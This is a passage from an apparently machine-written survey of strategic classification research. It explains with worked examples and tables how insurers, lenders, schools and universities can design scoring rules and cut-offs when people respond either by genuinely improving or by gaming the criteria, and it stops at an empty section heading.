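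To find the rule with the best outcomes, the insurer first publishes a rule that gives every feature a weight of zero, and records average safety. It then rewards one feature at a time and records how much average safety changes. In the example, the changes are 2 for car ownership, 0 for minivans and −1 for licences. The best weights are proportional to these changes. Scaled so that their squares add up to 1, they are about 0.89, 0 and −0.45. This rule raises average safety by about 2.24, compared with 2 for rewarding car ownership alone.

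This takes one more round than there are visible features, or a single round if the insurer tries the rules on separate groups of customers at the same time. With enough customers in each round, the resulting rule is very likely to be as close to the best one as the insurer wants. The insurer does not need to know how many hidden features there are.

The method relies on the assumptions that outcomes are a linear function of features, that the cost of effort is quadratic, and that everyone who responds chooses the best response and gets the same results from it. Doubling a weight therefore doubles its effect on safety, and the effects of different weights add up. New customers also have to arrive in each round. According to the paper, its experiments make decisions less accurate while they last, and they suit outcomes that appear quickly, such as short-term loan repayment, better than success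 over a career.

Accurate prediction is harder. If features are measured relative to their averages and people's responses are unrelated to their starting features, the error has two parts: the error the rule would make if nobody responded, and its error in predicting how the responses change outcomes. Lowering one can raise the other, and the total can have several local minima, so a search may settle on one that isn't the lowest. The paper shows how to find the best rule when the rule that fits the original data overestimates the benefits of people's responses, which is likely when much of the response is gaming.

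The third aim, learning the true effects, requires every feature that affects the outcome to be visible. The evaluator measures how people's features vary without a rule, then rewards each feature in turn to see how people respond. It uses these measurements to find the rule that would make features vary in the way most useful for estimating the effects, publishes that rule, and fits an ordinary regression to the results. With enough data, the estimates come as close to the true effects as the evaluator wants, provided that people's natural differences and responses together cover every feature.

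The paper states that when everything is visible, a rule whose weights equal the true effects serves all three aims. That is right for prediction, but the paper's formula for the best outcomes also depends on how easily people can change each feature. Suppose two features matter equally, but an hour of effort moves the first twice as far as the second. If the squares of the weights must add up to 1, equal weights, which match the true effects, give an improvement of 3.54, while weights in the ratio 4 to 1 give 4.12.

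### Refitting the rule to people's responses

Many evaluators would rather not run such experiments. A bank, for example, may not want to ignore most of what it knows about its customers just to find out which facts matter. *Gaming Helps! Learning from Strategic Interactions in Natural Dynamics* (Bechavod, Ligett and colleagues, 2021) shows that evaluators can learn the same information by periodically refitting their rule.

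They imagine a university whose records show that an applicant's school grades and the make of car the parents drive to the visit day both predict success. Suppose the two have always matched perfectly, and that each extra point of grades raises success by one point while cars have no effect. A rule that gives each a weight of 0.5 fits the old data as well as one that uses only grades. If the university publishes the first rule, families start renting better cars. A family that raises its car score by 4 gains 2 points of predicted success and no actual success. When the university refits its rule to the old and new data together, the only weights that fit are 1 for grades and 0 for cars.

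In the full model, each applicant has a limited budget and spends it on the single feature that raises their score most per unit of budget. The university keeps one rule for a batch of applicants, then refits it by least squares to the data from all applicants so far. Bechavod and colleagues prove that the university's estimates become accurate for every feature that enough applicants have changed.

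The method can get stuck if nobody changes a feature. Suppose two features add 1 and 2 points of success per unit, everyone starts with zero of both, and each applicant can add one unit of either. If the initial rule favours the first feature, everyone adds a unit of that one and achieves a success of 1. The university learns that the first feature's weight should be 1 but nothing about the second. If it then chooses the smallest weights among equally good fits, as is common, it sets the second weight to zero, and nobody ever adds the more valuable feature.

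Bechavod and colleagues instead give a large weight to whatever the data leave undetermined. If the university sets the second weight to 5, the next batch adds to the second feature and achieves a success of 2, so the university corrects the weight to 2. If the batches are large enough, it learns every weight after at most as many batches as there are features. With batches of the best size, quadrupling the number of applicants halves the guaranteed limit on the error. But the university is now running an experiment, and for one batch it may be offering a large reward for something worthless.

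Frankel and Kartik's evaluator also keeps refitting its rule, but ends up at a fixed point where gaming continues. Bechavod and colleagues get a better result because they assume the university sees every feature that matters and nothing hidden affects both features and success. Under these assumptions, ordinary regression would find the true effects even without any responses, as long as the features were not perfectly correlated. People's responses help by making features that used to change together vary separately. The changes also have to be real, because if applicants cheated in exams instead of studying, the university would see higher grades without more success and might wrongly conclude that knowledge does not matter.

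### When background affects both scores and success

Hidden influences are common. For example, students from richer families may get higher test scores and also do better at university for other reasons. *Strategic Instrumental Variable Regression* (Harris, Ngo and colleagues, 2022) shows how an evaluator can find the effect of scores even then, by varying its rule.

Suppose each extra point on an admission test raises a student's university mark by 0.1. Advantaged students start with higher test scores, and their university marks are also 10 points higher for reasons unrelated to the test. The university gives the test a low weight in some weeks and a high weight in others, and everyone prepares more when the weight is high.

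| | Test score, low weight | University mark, low weight | Test score, high weight | University mark, high weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Advantaged | 60 | 66 | 65 | 66.5 |
| Disadvantaged | 40 | 54 | 45 | 54.5 |
| Average | 50 | 60 | 55 | 60.5 |

Within any week, students who score 20 points higher on the test get 12 more marks, so an ordinary regression would estimate the effect at 0.6 marks per point. Comparing the averages across weeks gives the correct effect of 0.1 marks per point, since the higher weight raised scores by 5 points and marks by 0.5.

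The published weight acts here as an *instrument*, which is something that moves a possible cause without being tangled up with the hidden influences. It has to meet three conditions:

- It changes the features. Applicants have to know the rule and respond to it.
- It affects outcomes only through those features.
- It is unrelated to applicants' hidden backgrounds. A university that raised the weight whenever richer students applied would break this condition.

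When there are several features, the evaluator can estimate the effect of each with *two-stage least squares*, which combines a regression of the features on the published weights with a regression of outcomes on the same weights. The weights must vary in enough different ways to separate the features' effects. Past rule changes can provide this variation if they meet the conditions. Otherwise, a university that admits students throughout the year can vary its weights randomly around a sensible rule.

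Harris and colleagues prove that the estimates approach the true effects as applicants accumulate, with an error of at most roughly

constant ÷ (variance of the weights × √number of applicants).

They acknowledge that random weights may seem unfair and suggest keeping the variation within acceptable limits, but with less variation the university needs many more applicants. Halving the standard deviation of the weights makes the error bound four times as large, and offsetting that takes 16 times as many applicants.

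Harris and colleagues tested the method on simulated applicants based on records of 1,000 real students. In the simulation, high-school grades affected university grades, but SAT scores did not. Ordinary regression wrongly estimated that 100 extra SAT points would raise university grades by about 0.05 of a grade point, while the estimate using the instrument approached zero. This shows that the method works when its assumptions hold, but not whether real SAT scores affect university grades. Harris and colleagues note that their assumptions of linear effects, quadratic costs and applicants who fully understand the rule need checking in each setting.

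The second condition fails for the car insurer. Rewarding car ownership also changes how carefully people drive, which the insurer cannot observe. The method would therefore estimate the benefit of owning a car as 2, although its direct effect is zero. If the insurer only wants safer drivers, 2 is the right number to use, but this does not mean that giving a car to someone who did not choose to buy one would have the same effect.

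Universities also see university marks only for the students they admit. A new rule changes who gets in as well as how hard applicants work, so average marks may rise only because the university picked different people. Vo, Aadil and colleagues (2023), in *Causal Strategic Learning with Competitive Selection*, show that the instrument then fails, and propose multiplying all the weights by the same number. If everyone gets the same results from the same effort, this raises everyone's score equally, so a university that selects by rank admits the same kinds of people as before. Any change in their average marks must then come from the change in their features. The university can find the effect of each feature by comparing several such pairs of rules, each with a different balance of weights.

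Students who apply to several universities respond to all their admission rules at once but can accept only one place. In that case, Vo and colleagues' correction works only if every university rescales its weights at the same time, and the researchers suggest a regulator may have to organise this. The assumption that effort is equally effective for everyone is also doubtful where some students have better tutors, which is the same difference in gaming ability that worried Frankel and Kartik.

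### When is a rule based on causes accurate?

*The Role of Causal Features in Strategic Classification for Robustness and Alignment* (Góis, Hegde and colleagues, 2026) examines when an evaluator that knows which features are causal should ignore all the others, even though they help with prediction before people respond.

One of the paper's examples can be told as a story about loans. Applicants' incomes are spread evenly between −1 and 1, where 0 is the level at which anyone can repay. Half of the applicants have family support, which the bank cannot see and which lets them repay with an income as low as −0.5. Education does not affect repayment, but applicants with family support tend to be more educated. Getting a loan is worth 0.5 to an applicant, and raising income by one unit costs 1.

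The bank cannot tell which applicants with incomes between −0.5 and 0 will repay. If it sets the bar at 0 and ignores education, all of them find it worthwhile to raise their income to 0, where everyone can repay. Applicants below −0.5 do not raise their income and could not have repaid, so the bank makes no mistakes. However, half of those who raise their income had family support and could have repaid without doing so.

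Góis and colleagues prove that a causal rule can reach zero error in this way whenever people are willing to make enough effort to leave the uncertain region. The proof assumes that repayment depends only on the causal features and the hidden factor, and that raising the causal features never makes repayment less likely. The rule still makes no errors if applicants become willing to make even more effort, since they can get a loan only by becoming able to repay it.

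If applicants are unwilling to spend as much as 0.5, some who could repay cannot reach the threshold. At a budget of 0.4, the bank wrongly rejects 2.5 per cent of all applicants. The causal rule is still the best linear rule until the budget falls to about a third. Below that, a rule that also uses education does better.

If luck also affects repayment, no rule can be perfect. Góis and colleagues consider a bank that trains its rule on data from before anyone has responded to the rule. They measure error by *cross-entropy loss*, which heavily penalises confident forecasts that turn out wrong. A forecast of 50 per cent for everyone has a loss of 1 bit per applicant. Their analysis implies that the best causal rule never has a higher loss than this, because the link between income and repayment stays the same when people change their incomes.

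A rule that uses education has no such limit. Suppose the bank lends only to people whose forecast chance of repaying is at least 99 per cent, and applicants take cheap courses until they just reach that threshold. If only half of them repay, the average loss is about 3.3 bits per applicant. With a threshold of 99.99 per cent, it is about 6.6 bits. But in simulations where the non-causal feature was hard to change, the rule that used it did slightly better than the causal one. A bank that ignores such features therefore gives up some accuracy in return for protection against gaming it did not foresee.

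That protection depends on the hidden factor not affecting the causal features. In Góis and colleagues' graph, socioeconomic status influences education and repayment but not income, which is hard to believe. If richer families also help their children into better-paid jobs, part of the link between income and repayment comes from family background, and the link will weaken when people from less wealthy families raise their incomes. The bank would then need something like Harris and colleagues' instrument to find the true effect of income.

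### When do applicants gain from a causal rule?

In the loan example, the causal rule accepts fewer people than the best linear rule from before anyone responded, which also uses education:

| | Rule fitted to old data | Causal rule |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants who get a loan | 87% | 75% |
| Applicants who get a loan and default | 16% | 0% |
| Average cost of responding | 0.055 | 0.0625 |
| Average net gain, ignoring the cost of default | 0.381 | 0.3125 |

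Applicants who care only about getting the loan prefer the old rule. Góis and colleagues prove more generally that, under their conditions, applicants with only short-term aims are worse off when an evaluator starts to account for their responses.

However, borrowers who default can lose their homes. When Góis and colleagues include this harm, applicants as a group do better under the causal rule once the harm to a borrower from defaulting reaches about 0.43. A loan is worth 0.5, so even borrowers who default may be slightly better off at that point. The group still gains from the causal rule because some people who would have gamed the old rule raise their incomes instead, and then keep both the loan and the house.

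## How should a classifier be chosen when people can both improve and game?

Many evaluations end in a yes or a no, as when a bank decides on a loan or an examiner decides whether a candidate passes. Everyone has some reason to do more when a score keeps rising with effort, but with a cut-off, only people a little below it have a reason to try, and they stop as soon as they reach it. The evaluator therefore has to decide whom to put just below the cut-off, as well as what to reward.

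### Three cut-offs for three aims

Suppose a college wants to admit applicants who know at least 60 of the 100 topics in a syllabus. Before anyone prepares, an applicant's test score equals the number of topics they know. There are 200 applicants. Half have scores spread evenly from 0 to 100, and the other half have scores spread evenly from 45 to 55. Anyone can raise their score by up to 10 points, and will do so if it gets them in. Half of any gain comes from learning and half from tricks.

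| Cut-off | Admitted | Admitted with fewer than 60 topics | Topics learned in total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 55 | 155 | 115 | 275 |
| 60 | 100 | 60 | 212.5 |
| 65 | 45 | 0 | 25 |
| 70 | 40 | 0 | 25 |

If nobody responded to the rule, a cut-off of 60 would be perfect. Once applicants respond, everyone who starts between 50 and 60 reaches a score of 60 while knowing fewer than 60 topics. With a cut-off of 65, an applicant who starts at 55 gains 10 points and 5 topics, and ends up knowing exactly 60. Any cut-off from 65 to 70 produces no mistakes, but 65 also leads five people to become qualified. A college that wanted applicants to learn as much as possible would choose 55, because the many applicants who start between 45 and 55 could then reach the cut-off, but it would admit 115 people who weren't ready.

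The most accurate cut-off depends on how much of the preparation is learning and how much is tricks. If it were all learning, a cut-off of 60 would make no mistakes, and 60 applicants would become qualified. If it were all tricks, only a cut-off of 70 would work, for the same reason that Hardt and colleagues' school has to require more books.

In *Anticipating Gaming to Incentivize Improvement* (2025), applicants choose between improving and manipulating instead of doing a fixed mixture of both. A firm that anticipates their responses again sets a higher cut-off than one that doesn't. Under the lower cut-off, only some unqualified applicants improve, and many manipulate.

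### Raising the quality of everyone

A government that sets health-insurance premiums may care more about how healthy people become than about classifying them correctly. *Maximizing Welfare with Incentive-Aware Evaluation Mechanisms* (Haghtalab, Immorlica and colleagues, 2020) studies an evaluator that wants the highest average quality after people respond. Quality is a weighted sum of features, some of them hidden. The government might see vaccination records, for example, but not diet or exercise. The cost of changing one's features is proportional to the straight-line distance between the old and new features.

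The best linear score projects the true-quality weights onto the visible features, which means dropping the hidden features and keeping the other weights in proportion, and then scales the result up as far as the limit on weights allows. Suppose three features have weights of 2/3, 2/3 and 1/3 in true quality, and the first is hidden. Agents move in the direction of the published weights because that gains the most points for a given distance. A step of length 1 raises quality by 0.745 if the evaluator weights the visible features 2 to 1, by 0.707 if it weights them equally, and by 0.667 if it puts all the weight on the second feature.

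The evaluator can find this rule without any data on the population. A visible feature gets no extra weight for predicting a hidden one, because the aim is to change people rather than predict them. Oddly, agents in the model who face a linear score either stay put or move without limit, since each further step adds the same cost and the same reward. But the argument about direction would also hold with quadratic costs, under which agents move a finite distance.

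The projection can do very badly when there is a cut-off. Suppose a school can observe writing and arithmetic but not persistence, and all three matter equally. Every pupil has a writing score of 0, arithmetic scores are spread evenly from −10 to 10, and pupils will move at most 1 unit to pass. If the school sets a bar of 1 on writing alone, every pupil moves a full unit and average quality rises by 0.577. If it uses the projection, which weights the two subjects equally, then wherever the bar is set, at most 7 per cent of pupils are below it but within reach. Those pupils move half a unit on average, so average quality across all pupils rises by only 0.029.

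The gain from a cut-off rule is the rise in quality per unit moved in the rewarded direction, multiplied by the average distance people move, counting zero for those who stay put. Haghtalab and colleagues' algorithm tries many values for the rise in quality per unit. For each value, it finds the rule that puts the most people within reach of the cut-off, and also considers the same rule with the cut-off raised by half that reach. It then picks the best of these rules, which is guaranteed to achieve at least a quarter of the best possible gain, minus an error that the evaluator can make as small as it likes.

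To see where the quarter comes from, suppose that people will move up to 8 points and that the rule with the most people within reach has 100. No rule that rewards an equally useful direction can produce more than 100 × 8 = 800 points of movement. If at least 50 of the 100 start 4 or more points below the bar, they move at least 200 points in total. Otherwise, at least 50 start less than 4 points below it. Raising the bar by 4 puts those people between 4 and 8 points below it, so they also move at least 200 points in total.

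The guarantee requires the algorithm to have a tool for finding the rule that puts the most people within reach, a problem that is computationally hard in general. It also requires features to contain some random noise, so that tilting the rule slightly doesn't put many people out of reach at once.

The answer is simpler if every feature is visible and quality is binary. The evaluator should then publish the true standard, because everyone who finds it worthwhile to meet the standard will do so. This approach fails when quality comes in degrees. Suppose people at or above 0 have a quality of 0.1 and everyone else has 0, positions are spread evenly from −1 to 1, and moving one unit costs 1. If the reward equals quality, only people within 0.1 of the line will cross it, leaving 55 per cent of the population at or above 0. A reward of 1 for being at or above 0 would bring everyone across.

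Haghtalab and colleagues assume that quality remains the same function of a person's features after the person changes them. The model can represent gaming only as a visible feature with no weight in quality, which the best linear score ignores. This is reasonable for vaccinations but less so for SAT scores, because the model cannot treat the same rise in score as real for one student and fake for another. The model also assumes that rewarding a visible feature does not change hidden ones. That assumption fails in the car insurance example, where owning a car made people drive more carefully.

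### Accuracy when outcomes change too

Some evaluators only want to make correct decisions, but people's responses still change which decisions are correct. *Causal Strategic Classification* (Horowitz and Rosenfeld, 2023) divides the visible features into causal ones, which affect the outcome, and correlative ones, which are only correlated with a hidden cause of it. After people change their features, the outcome depends on the new causal features and the unchanged hidden causes.

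Suppose 60 per cent of borrowers with a score of 60 repay their loans, as do 70 per cent of those with a score of 70. The lender sets a bar at 70, and everyone at 60 moves up to it. If the score is only correlative, the movers still repay at 60 per cent. With equal numbers in the two groups, the repayment rate at 70 falls to 65 per cent. If the score is causal and unrelated to the hidden influences, the movers now repay at 70 per cent. The lender then has to cope only with a change in how many people have each score, because the repayment rate at each score stays the same.

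Horowitz and Rosenfeld's method estimates how outcomes depend on features, predicts how people would respond to a candidate rule, and judges the rule by its accuracy after they respond. Responses can make people easier to classify. In one simulation, the best rule was right 80 per cent of the time when nobody could respond. When people could respond, the method reached 89 per cent because its rule led people whose outcomes were hard to predict to change their features to values at which nearly everyone succeeds.

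They also tested the method on card-fraud and spam data with simulated responses:

| | Card fraud: accuracy | Card fraud: users' average payoff | Spam: accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignores responses | 66.7% | 0.25 | 75.4% |
| Treats every response as gaming | 78.4% | −0.16 | 84.0% |
| Allows outcomes to change | 87.8% | −0.65 | 92.7% |

In the card-fraud data, about 14 per cent of users changed from a bad outcome to a good one under the third rule, but users as a group were worse off because they spent so much on responding. In the spam data, the researchers included a trap, a feature that helps up to a point and does harm beyond it. The rule that treated every response as gaming led 7 per cent of users into the trap. Its accuracy appeared to be 91 per cent because it was based on the assumption that users' outcomes had not changed.

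These results are better evidence about the algorithm than about fraud or spam, because the researchers chose which features were causal and generated the outcomes themselves. In addition, most of the card-fraud features are statistical composites of transaction records, which no cardholder could set out to improve. The evaluator must specify which features are causal for the method to work, though accuracy fell only gradually as mistakes about this increased.

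Horowitz and Rosenfeld also give an example in which accuracy and improvement conflict. There are 100 qualified people and 100 unqualified people, and 50 of the unqualified people could become qualified. Any rule that leads those 50 to improve also accepts the other 50. The best rule for improvement therefore produces 50 newly qualified people and 50 mistakes, while the most accurate rule rejects all 100 unqualified people and none of them improve.

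### Removing the criteria that people game

Ahmadi, Beyhaghi and colleagues (2022), in *On classification of strategic agents who can both game and improve*, model gaming and improvement together and ask how an evaluator can accept as many qualified people as possible without accepting any unqualified ones. In the general version of the model, the evaluator chooses which criteria to use from a list. Each agent then meets the criterion that takes the least effort, if any is worth the effort. Meeting a given criterion may make one agent truly qualified but leave another unqualified.

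Suppose a school could award its diploma for an exam, a portfolio or an internship. The table shows the cost of each route to three students and whether each student would learn the trade or game the requirement by taking it. A dash means the route is too costly for that student.

| | Exam | Portfolio | Internship |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ivy | 2, games | 4, learns | – |
| Jack | – | 3, games | 5, learns |
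| Kim | 3, learns | – | 6, learns |

Ahmadi and colleagues' algorithm starts with every criterion and removes any that someone games. Ivy games the exam when all three criteria are available, so the school drops it. Ivy then learns through the portfolio, but Jack games it, so the school drops that too. Only the internship is left. Jack and Kim both learn through it, but Ivy gets no diploma.

No other list of routes does better without letting someone game. Ivy games the exam when all three routes are open because it is her easiest route. It would still be her easiest if the school offered fewer, so she would game any list that includes it. The same reasoning applies to every later removal. The algorithm therefore ends with the longest list that nobody games, and anyone who could qualify under a shorter list can also qualify under this one. Removing more routes can bring gaming back, because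 a student who loses an honest route may game the next easiest one.

The school can choose its criteria without knowing the table in advance. It offers all the criteria to a batch of students, tests those who qualify, drops a criterion that someone has gamed, and repeats with a new batch until nobody games. With ten criteria, about 1,060 students are enough for the school to be 95 per cent sure that at most 5 per cent of future students will game the final list and that the share who truly qualify will be within 5 percentage points of the best possible.

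The problem becomes NP-hard if the school will tolerate a few gamers. Suppose each criterion attracts exactly one gamer and the school will tolerate five. It then has to find the five criteria that together reach the most honest students, which is a well-known NP-hard problem.

### One linear rule for gaming and improvement

Ahmadi and colleagues also study a linear model with two kinds of features. Changing an improvement feature changes a person's true quality, while changing a gaming feature does not, though its original value is still informative about quality. The cost of changing features is the same for everyone, and acceptance is worth 1.

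Suppose a bank scores applicants on money management, which they can improve by taking a course, and on card utilisation, which they can game as Ball's borrowers do. Someone is creditworthy if the two scores, before any gaming, add up to at least 20. Approval is worth 1 to each applicant. A point of money management costs 0.25 and a point of utilisation costs 0.20, so nobody will add more than 4 points to the first or 5 to the second. Leo has scores of 12 and 10 and is already creditworthy. Mia has 9 and 8, so she could become creditworthy by adding 3 points of money management. Noor has 5 and 9 and would need to add 6 points of money management, which is more than anyone will add.

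| Rule | Leo | Mia | Noor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total of at least 20 | Accepted | Games and is wrongly accepted | Rejected |
| Total of at least 25 | Games and is rightly accepted | Rejected | Rejected |
| 1.5 × money management + utilisation of at least 26 | Accepted | Takes the course and is rightly accepted | Rejected |

Under the true standard in the first row, the easiest way to gain points is through utilisation. The second rule raises the bar by the most points anyone can gain by gaming, so it accepts the people who were already creditworthy but gives Mia no chance to improve. The third rule makes money management the easier way to gain points. Mia needs 3 points of it to pass, the same amount she needs to become creditworthy.

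Had the true standard already favoured an improvement feature, it would have been the best rule of any kind. Otherwise, Ahmadi and colleagues show how to find a rule like the third one, or to establish that none exists, by solving a linear programme for each improvement feature. The programme looks for weights and a bar that meet four conditions:

- The chosen feature is the cheapest way to gain points.
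- Everyone who is already qualified can pass.
- Nobody who is unable to become qualified can pass.
- Everyone else who could become qualified can reach the bar, and is qualified on reaching it.

Sometimes no linear rule works for every applicant. Suppose Omar also applies, with 15 for money management and 2 for utilisation. He too needs 3 more points of money management, but under the third rule he passes after adding only 1, and a bar high enough to make him add all 3 is out of Mia's reach. The bank could narrow the gap between them by giving money management less weight, but applicants would go back to gaming utilisation before the weight was low enough. It could instead accept anyone with at least 12 for money management and 8 for utilisation, or at least 18 and 2. That rule works for all four applicants, but finding the best rule of this kind is NP-hard unless someone supplies a manageable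 list of candidate targets.

The linear model assumes that each feature is wholly real or wholly fake, and this is its weak point. The assumption is plausible for a money-management course and for card utilisation, but not for a test score, which can rise through real improvement or gaming. The general model allows for this by letting the same criterion affect different people differently, but the evaluator then has to know those effects or test for them.

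### Learning the standard from past cases

So far the evaluator has known the true standard, but in practice it usually has to learn the standard from past cases. In *PAC Learning with Improvements*, Attias, Blum and colleagues (2025) found that people's ability to improve can make learning it easier. They assume that the true rule is fixed and that anyone who moves to a qualified person's features becomes qualified.

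Suppose applicants' skill is spread evenly from 0 to 100, the true bar is 60, and anyone can gain up to 5 points of real skill. The evaluator doesn't know the true bar, so it sets its own at the lowest skill of any successful past applicant. With 90 past cases, there is a 99 per cent chance that this falls between 60 and 65. If it does, everyone the evaluator accepts is qualified, and every qualified person below its bar can reach it, so the rule makes no mistakes. If nobody could improve, the evaluator would wrongly reject everyone between the true bar and its own, and no finite number of cases could be expected to close the gap completely.

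Attias and colleagues use "no mistakes" in a narrow sense. If the evaluator's bar is 64, someone at 57 could reach the true standard but not the bar, so they don't try. This isn't counted as a mistake, and neither is the effort of people who were already qualified. The result also depends on the gains being real. If all the gains came from gaming, a bar of 61 would admit everyone from 56 upwards, and 4 per cent of applicants would be admitted without being qualified.

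A classifier should generally be strict about doubtful cases. Wrongly rejecting someone does little damage if they can improve enough to be accepted, but if it wrongly accepts even one profile, everyone who can reach that profile may adopt it. Attias and colleagues assume the worst case, in which people with several ways to pass choose one that leaves them unqualified, if there is one. This makes sense if such ways are easier. Changing to pass can even make a qualified person unqualified, as when an endurance runner trains for strength to pass a test and loses stamina.

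Being strict is easy when the true rule sets a lower and an upper limit on each feature. The evaluator can use the narrowest limits that include every qualified person in its data, and these always lie inside the true ones. It is much harder if the rule may have gaps. Suppose everyone between 25 and 75 is qualified except those with one exact score, which the data almost certainly do not include. People inside this range cannot move, and people outside it can move anywhere. If the evaluator accepts only a small part of the range, it rejects many qualified people. If it accepts more, it will probably include the unqualified score, and in the worst case everyone outside the range moves there. The expected error is at least 25 per cent however much data the evaluator has, although the same rule is easy to learn when nobody changes their score in response.

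Sharma and Sun (2025), in *Conservative classifiers do consistently well with improving agents*, worked out exactly when an evaluator restricted to a given family of rules can learn, whatever moves people are able to make. The family must have finite VC dimension, a standard limit on its flexibility. Whenever the data include at least one unqualified person, the family must also contain a strictest rule that fits the data, meaning one that accepts only people whom every other fitting rule also accepts. If a large sample contains only qualified people, nearly everyone is already qualified, so any rule that fits will do.

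They also show that if people can move a certain distance in any direction, and qualified people are not too thinly spread, the evaluator can simply accept anyone whose features match those of a qualified person in its records. This rule becomes more accurate as people become able to move further, because more of them can reach a match. With pure gaming it becomes less accurate, and if everyone could copy anyone, accepting a single profile would mean accepting the whole population. The rule therefore relies on the model's assumption that people who acquire a qualified person's features become qualified themselves. A bank that lent to anyone whose records matched those of one good borrower would make bad loans if people could match those records without becoming more likely to repay.

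Past labels may also be wrong. A weak student who revised only a small part of the syllabus may pass because the questions happened to come from that part. If the school then treats that student's profile as safe, other students will aim for it. For linear rules, Sharma and Sun show how to allow for such errors when their rate is bounded and features follow a well-behaved, roughly bell-shaped distribution. Because a nearly correct rule is good enough if people can improve enough to make up the difference, the evaluator can match the lowest achievable error, which it could only approach in ordinary learning.

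### When a higher score only makes success more likely

A true rule with no exceptions is a strong assumption, since some people with excellent records fail. In Shrivastava and colleagues' model, people who change their features instead get the chance of success that goes with their new features. Whether a change is gaming or improvement then depends partly on where the evaluator sets the threshold.

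Suppose the chance of success is the score divided by 100. If the bar is 40, someone who moves up to it from 30 has only a 40 per cent chance of success, and one in seven of those who would have failed at 30 now succeeds. If the bar is 70, someone who moves up to it from 55 has a 70 per cent chance, and one in three of those who would have failed at 55 now succeeds.

When there is a single feature and a higher value always means a better chance of success, the best cut-off lies between the one that would be best if nobody responded and the one that would be best if every response were gaming. In the example below, scores are spread evenly from 0 to 100 and people can add up to 20 points. The chance of success follows an S-shaped (logistic) curve and is 27 per cent at a score of 40, 50 per cent at 50 and 73 per cent at 60.

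| The evaluator assumes that | Cut-off | Wrong decisions after people respond |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody responds | 50 | 18.1% |
| Responses change the chance of success | 67 | 10.2% |
| Every response is gaming | 70 | 10.5% |

An evaluator loses very little here by treating every response as gaming, but loses a lot by ignoring responses. Shrivastava and colleagues prove that, in their model, the linear rule that would be best if all responses were gaming always does at least as well as the best rule that ignores responses. They recommend the pure-gaming rule to evaluators who cannot estimate how success depends on features.

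The theorem compares ideal rules, and trained ones can behave differently. In a test on law-school data with simulated responses, a rule trained to resist gaming was wrong 30 per cent of the time, against 5 per cent for one trained as if nobody would respond. Shrivastava and colleagues' method did best on four of the five datasets. On income data from the American Community Survey, it was wrong 6 per cent of the time, against 20 per cent for the rule trained to resist gaming. But the simulation gave people who responded to the rule the chance of success assumed in the model, so it could not test that assumption.

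A lender could use its own records to test whether applicants are gaming or improving. After it publishes a cut-off, many applicants will score exactly at it. The lender can compare their repayment rate with that of earlier borrowers who had the same score before any cut-off was published. If the new borrowers default more often, some of the rise in their scores was probably gaming, and the lender should move its cut-off closer to the one it would choose if all of the rise were gaming.

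## Do secrecy, randomness or repeated evaluation encourage improvement?

In some of the classrooms Kleinberg and Raghavan model, no published grading rule makes studying worthwhile. For example, an hour of studying might add 1 point to each of two grades, while an hour of cheating adds 3 points to either one. The teacher could try keeping the weights on the two grades secret, choosing them at random, or grading the same students more than once.

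Keeping the grading rule secret or random doesn't encourage studying in this class. A student who divides the time between the two kinds of cheating raises both grades more than by studying, and so gets a higher score however the teacher weighs them. Hiding the rule can help with a different problem, where people do one useful task and neglect another.

### Hiding which task will count

In 1830 Jeremy Bentham argued that candidates for the civil service should not know which parts of the syllabus their examiners would test, so that they would have to learn all of it. Ederer, Holden and Meyer (2018), in *Gaming and strategic opacity in incentive provision*, work out when this kind of secrecy is worthwhile.

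Suppose a school wants a teacher to teach both reading and science. The teacher finds one subject 25 per cent more costly to teach, and only the teacher knows which. The total cost is ½(*e* + 1.25*h*)², where *e* is effort on the easier subject and *h* is effort on the harder one. If the school publishes a bonus of 4 per point in each subject, the teacher puts 4 units of effort into the easier subject and none into the harder one.

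If the school knew which subject a teacher found harder, it could pay 5 per point for that one, and the teacher would be willing to teach both. But if it offers a choice between extra pay for reading and extra pay for science, teachers choose it for the subject they find easier. Ederer and colleagues prove that no menu of published linear contracts gets both kinds of teacher to teach both subjects.

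Now suppose the school announces that it will toss a coin at the end of the year, then pay 9 per point in one subject and nothing in the other. A teacher who has taught only one subject may get no bonus at all. Teaching both is a form of insurance, and it appeals more to teachers who dislike risk. With *r* as the teacher's aversion to risk, their formulas give

*e* − *h* = ln(1.25)/(9*r*),

as long as this gap is below 4. The table assumes that test results contain no luck.

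| Scheme | Effort on easier subject | Effort on harder subject | Extra pay to cover the risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published bonus of 4 in each subject | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| Coin toss, *r* = 0.01 | 3.16 | 0.68 | 0.62 |
| Coin toss, *r* = 0.02 | 2.47 | 1.23 | 0.31 |
| Coin toss, *r* = 0.05 | 2.05 | 1.56 | 0.12 |

The most risk-averse teacher needs the least compensation, because teaching the subjects almost equally removes most of the risk.

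A published contract is better than the coin toss if the school knows which subject the teacher finds easier, if the teacher doesn't mind risk enough to teach both, or if the school's wish for balance is weaker than the teacher's preference between subjects. When the school cares enough about balance, Ederer and colleagues find three situations in which the coin toss beats every published linear contract:

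- The teacher only slightly prefers one subject.
- The teacher is very averse to risk and the tests contain little luck.
- Luck affects both tests in much the same way, or hardly at all.

These comparisons leave out nonlinear contracts. Ederer and colleagues accept that a complicated published contract could do better, but argue that people would find it hard to understand. In this example, though, a simple nonlinear contract does better. If the school pays 9 per point on whichever result is lower, the teacher puts 1.78 units into each subject and bears no risk. The case for the coin toss is therefore weaker than the comparison with linear contracts suggests, at least when tests are accurate.

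Kleinberg and Raghavan object that secret rules leak and favour insiders. If the school had picked reading in advance and a teacher found out, that teacher would drop science. If the school instead tosses a coin after the teaching is over, there is nothing to leak, although teachers have to trust the school to toss it fairly.

### When people are unsure what counts

The coin toss makes both subjects equally uncertain, but when people understand one activity better than another, they tend to favour it. Efthymiou and colleagues model agents who know only roughly how much each kind of effort will help and want at least a certain chance of passing.

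Suppose each unit of effort on either of two activities adds 1 point on average. The agent is sure of the return on the first, but the return on the second has a standard deviation of 0.3. If the agent wants a 95 per cent chance of passing with the least total effort, measured as the square root of the sum of the two squared efforts, the model implies about half as much effort on the second activity as on the first.

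Efthymiou and colleagues simulated patients trying to lower their assessed risk of heart disease. The doctor's rule uses diabetes, blood fats, blood pressure and obesity. It ignores diet, exercise, smoking and drinking because patients can misreport them. Patients who know the rule still put more effort into changing their habits than into treating the conditions directly, because a better diet improves all four conditions at once. As they become less sure how much each condition counts, they put a smaller share of their effort into changing habits.

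Uncertainty about the unwanted activities can also help by making them less attractive. An evaluator might therefore publish the weights on features it wants people to change and hide the other weights. That would not work for this doctor, because the value of a better diet depends on the hidden weights.

### Random decisions

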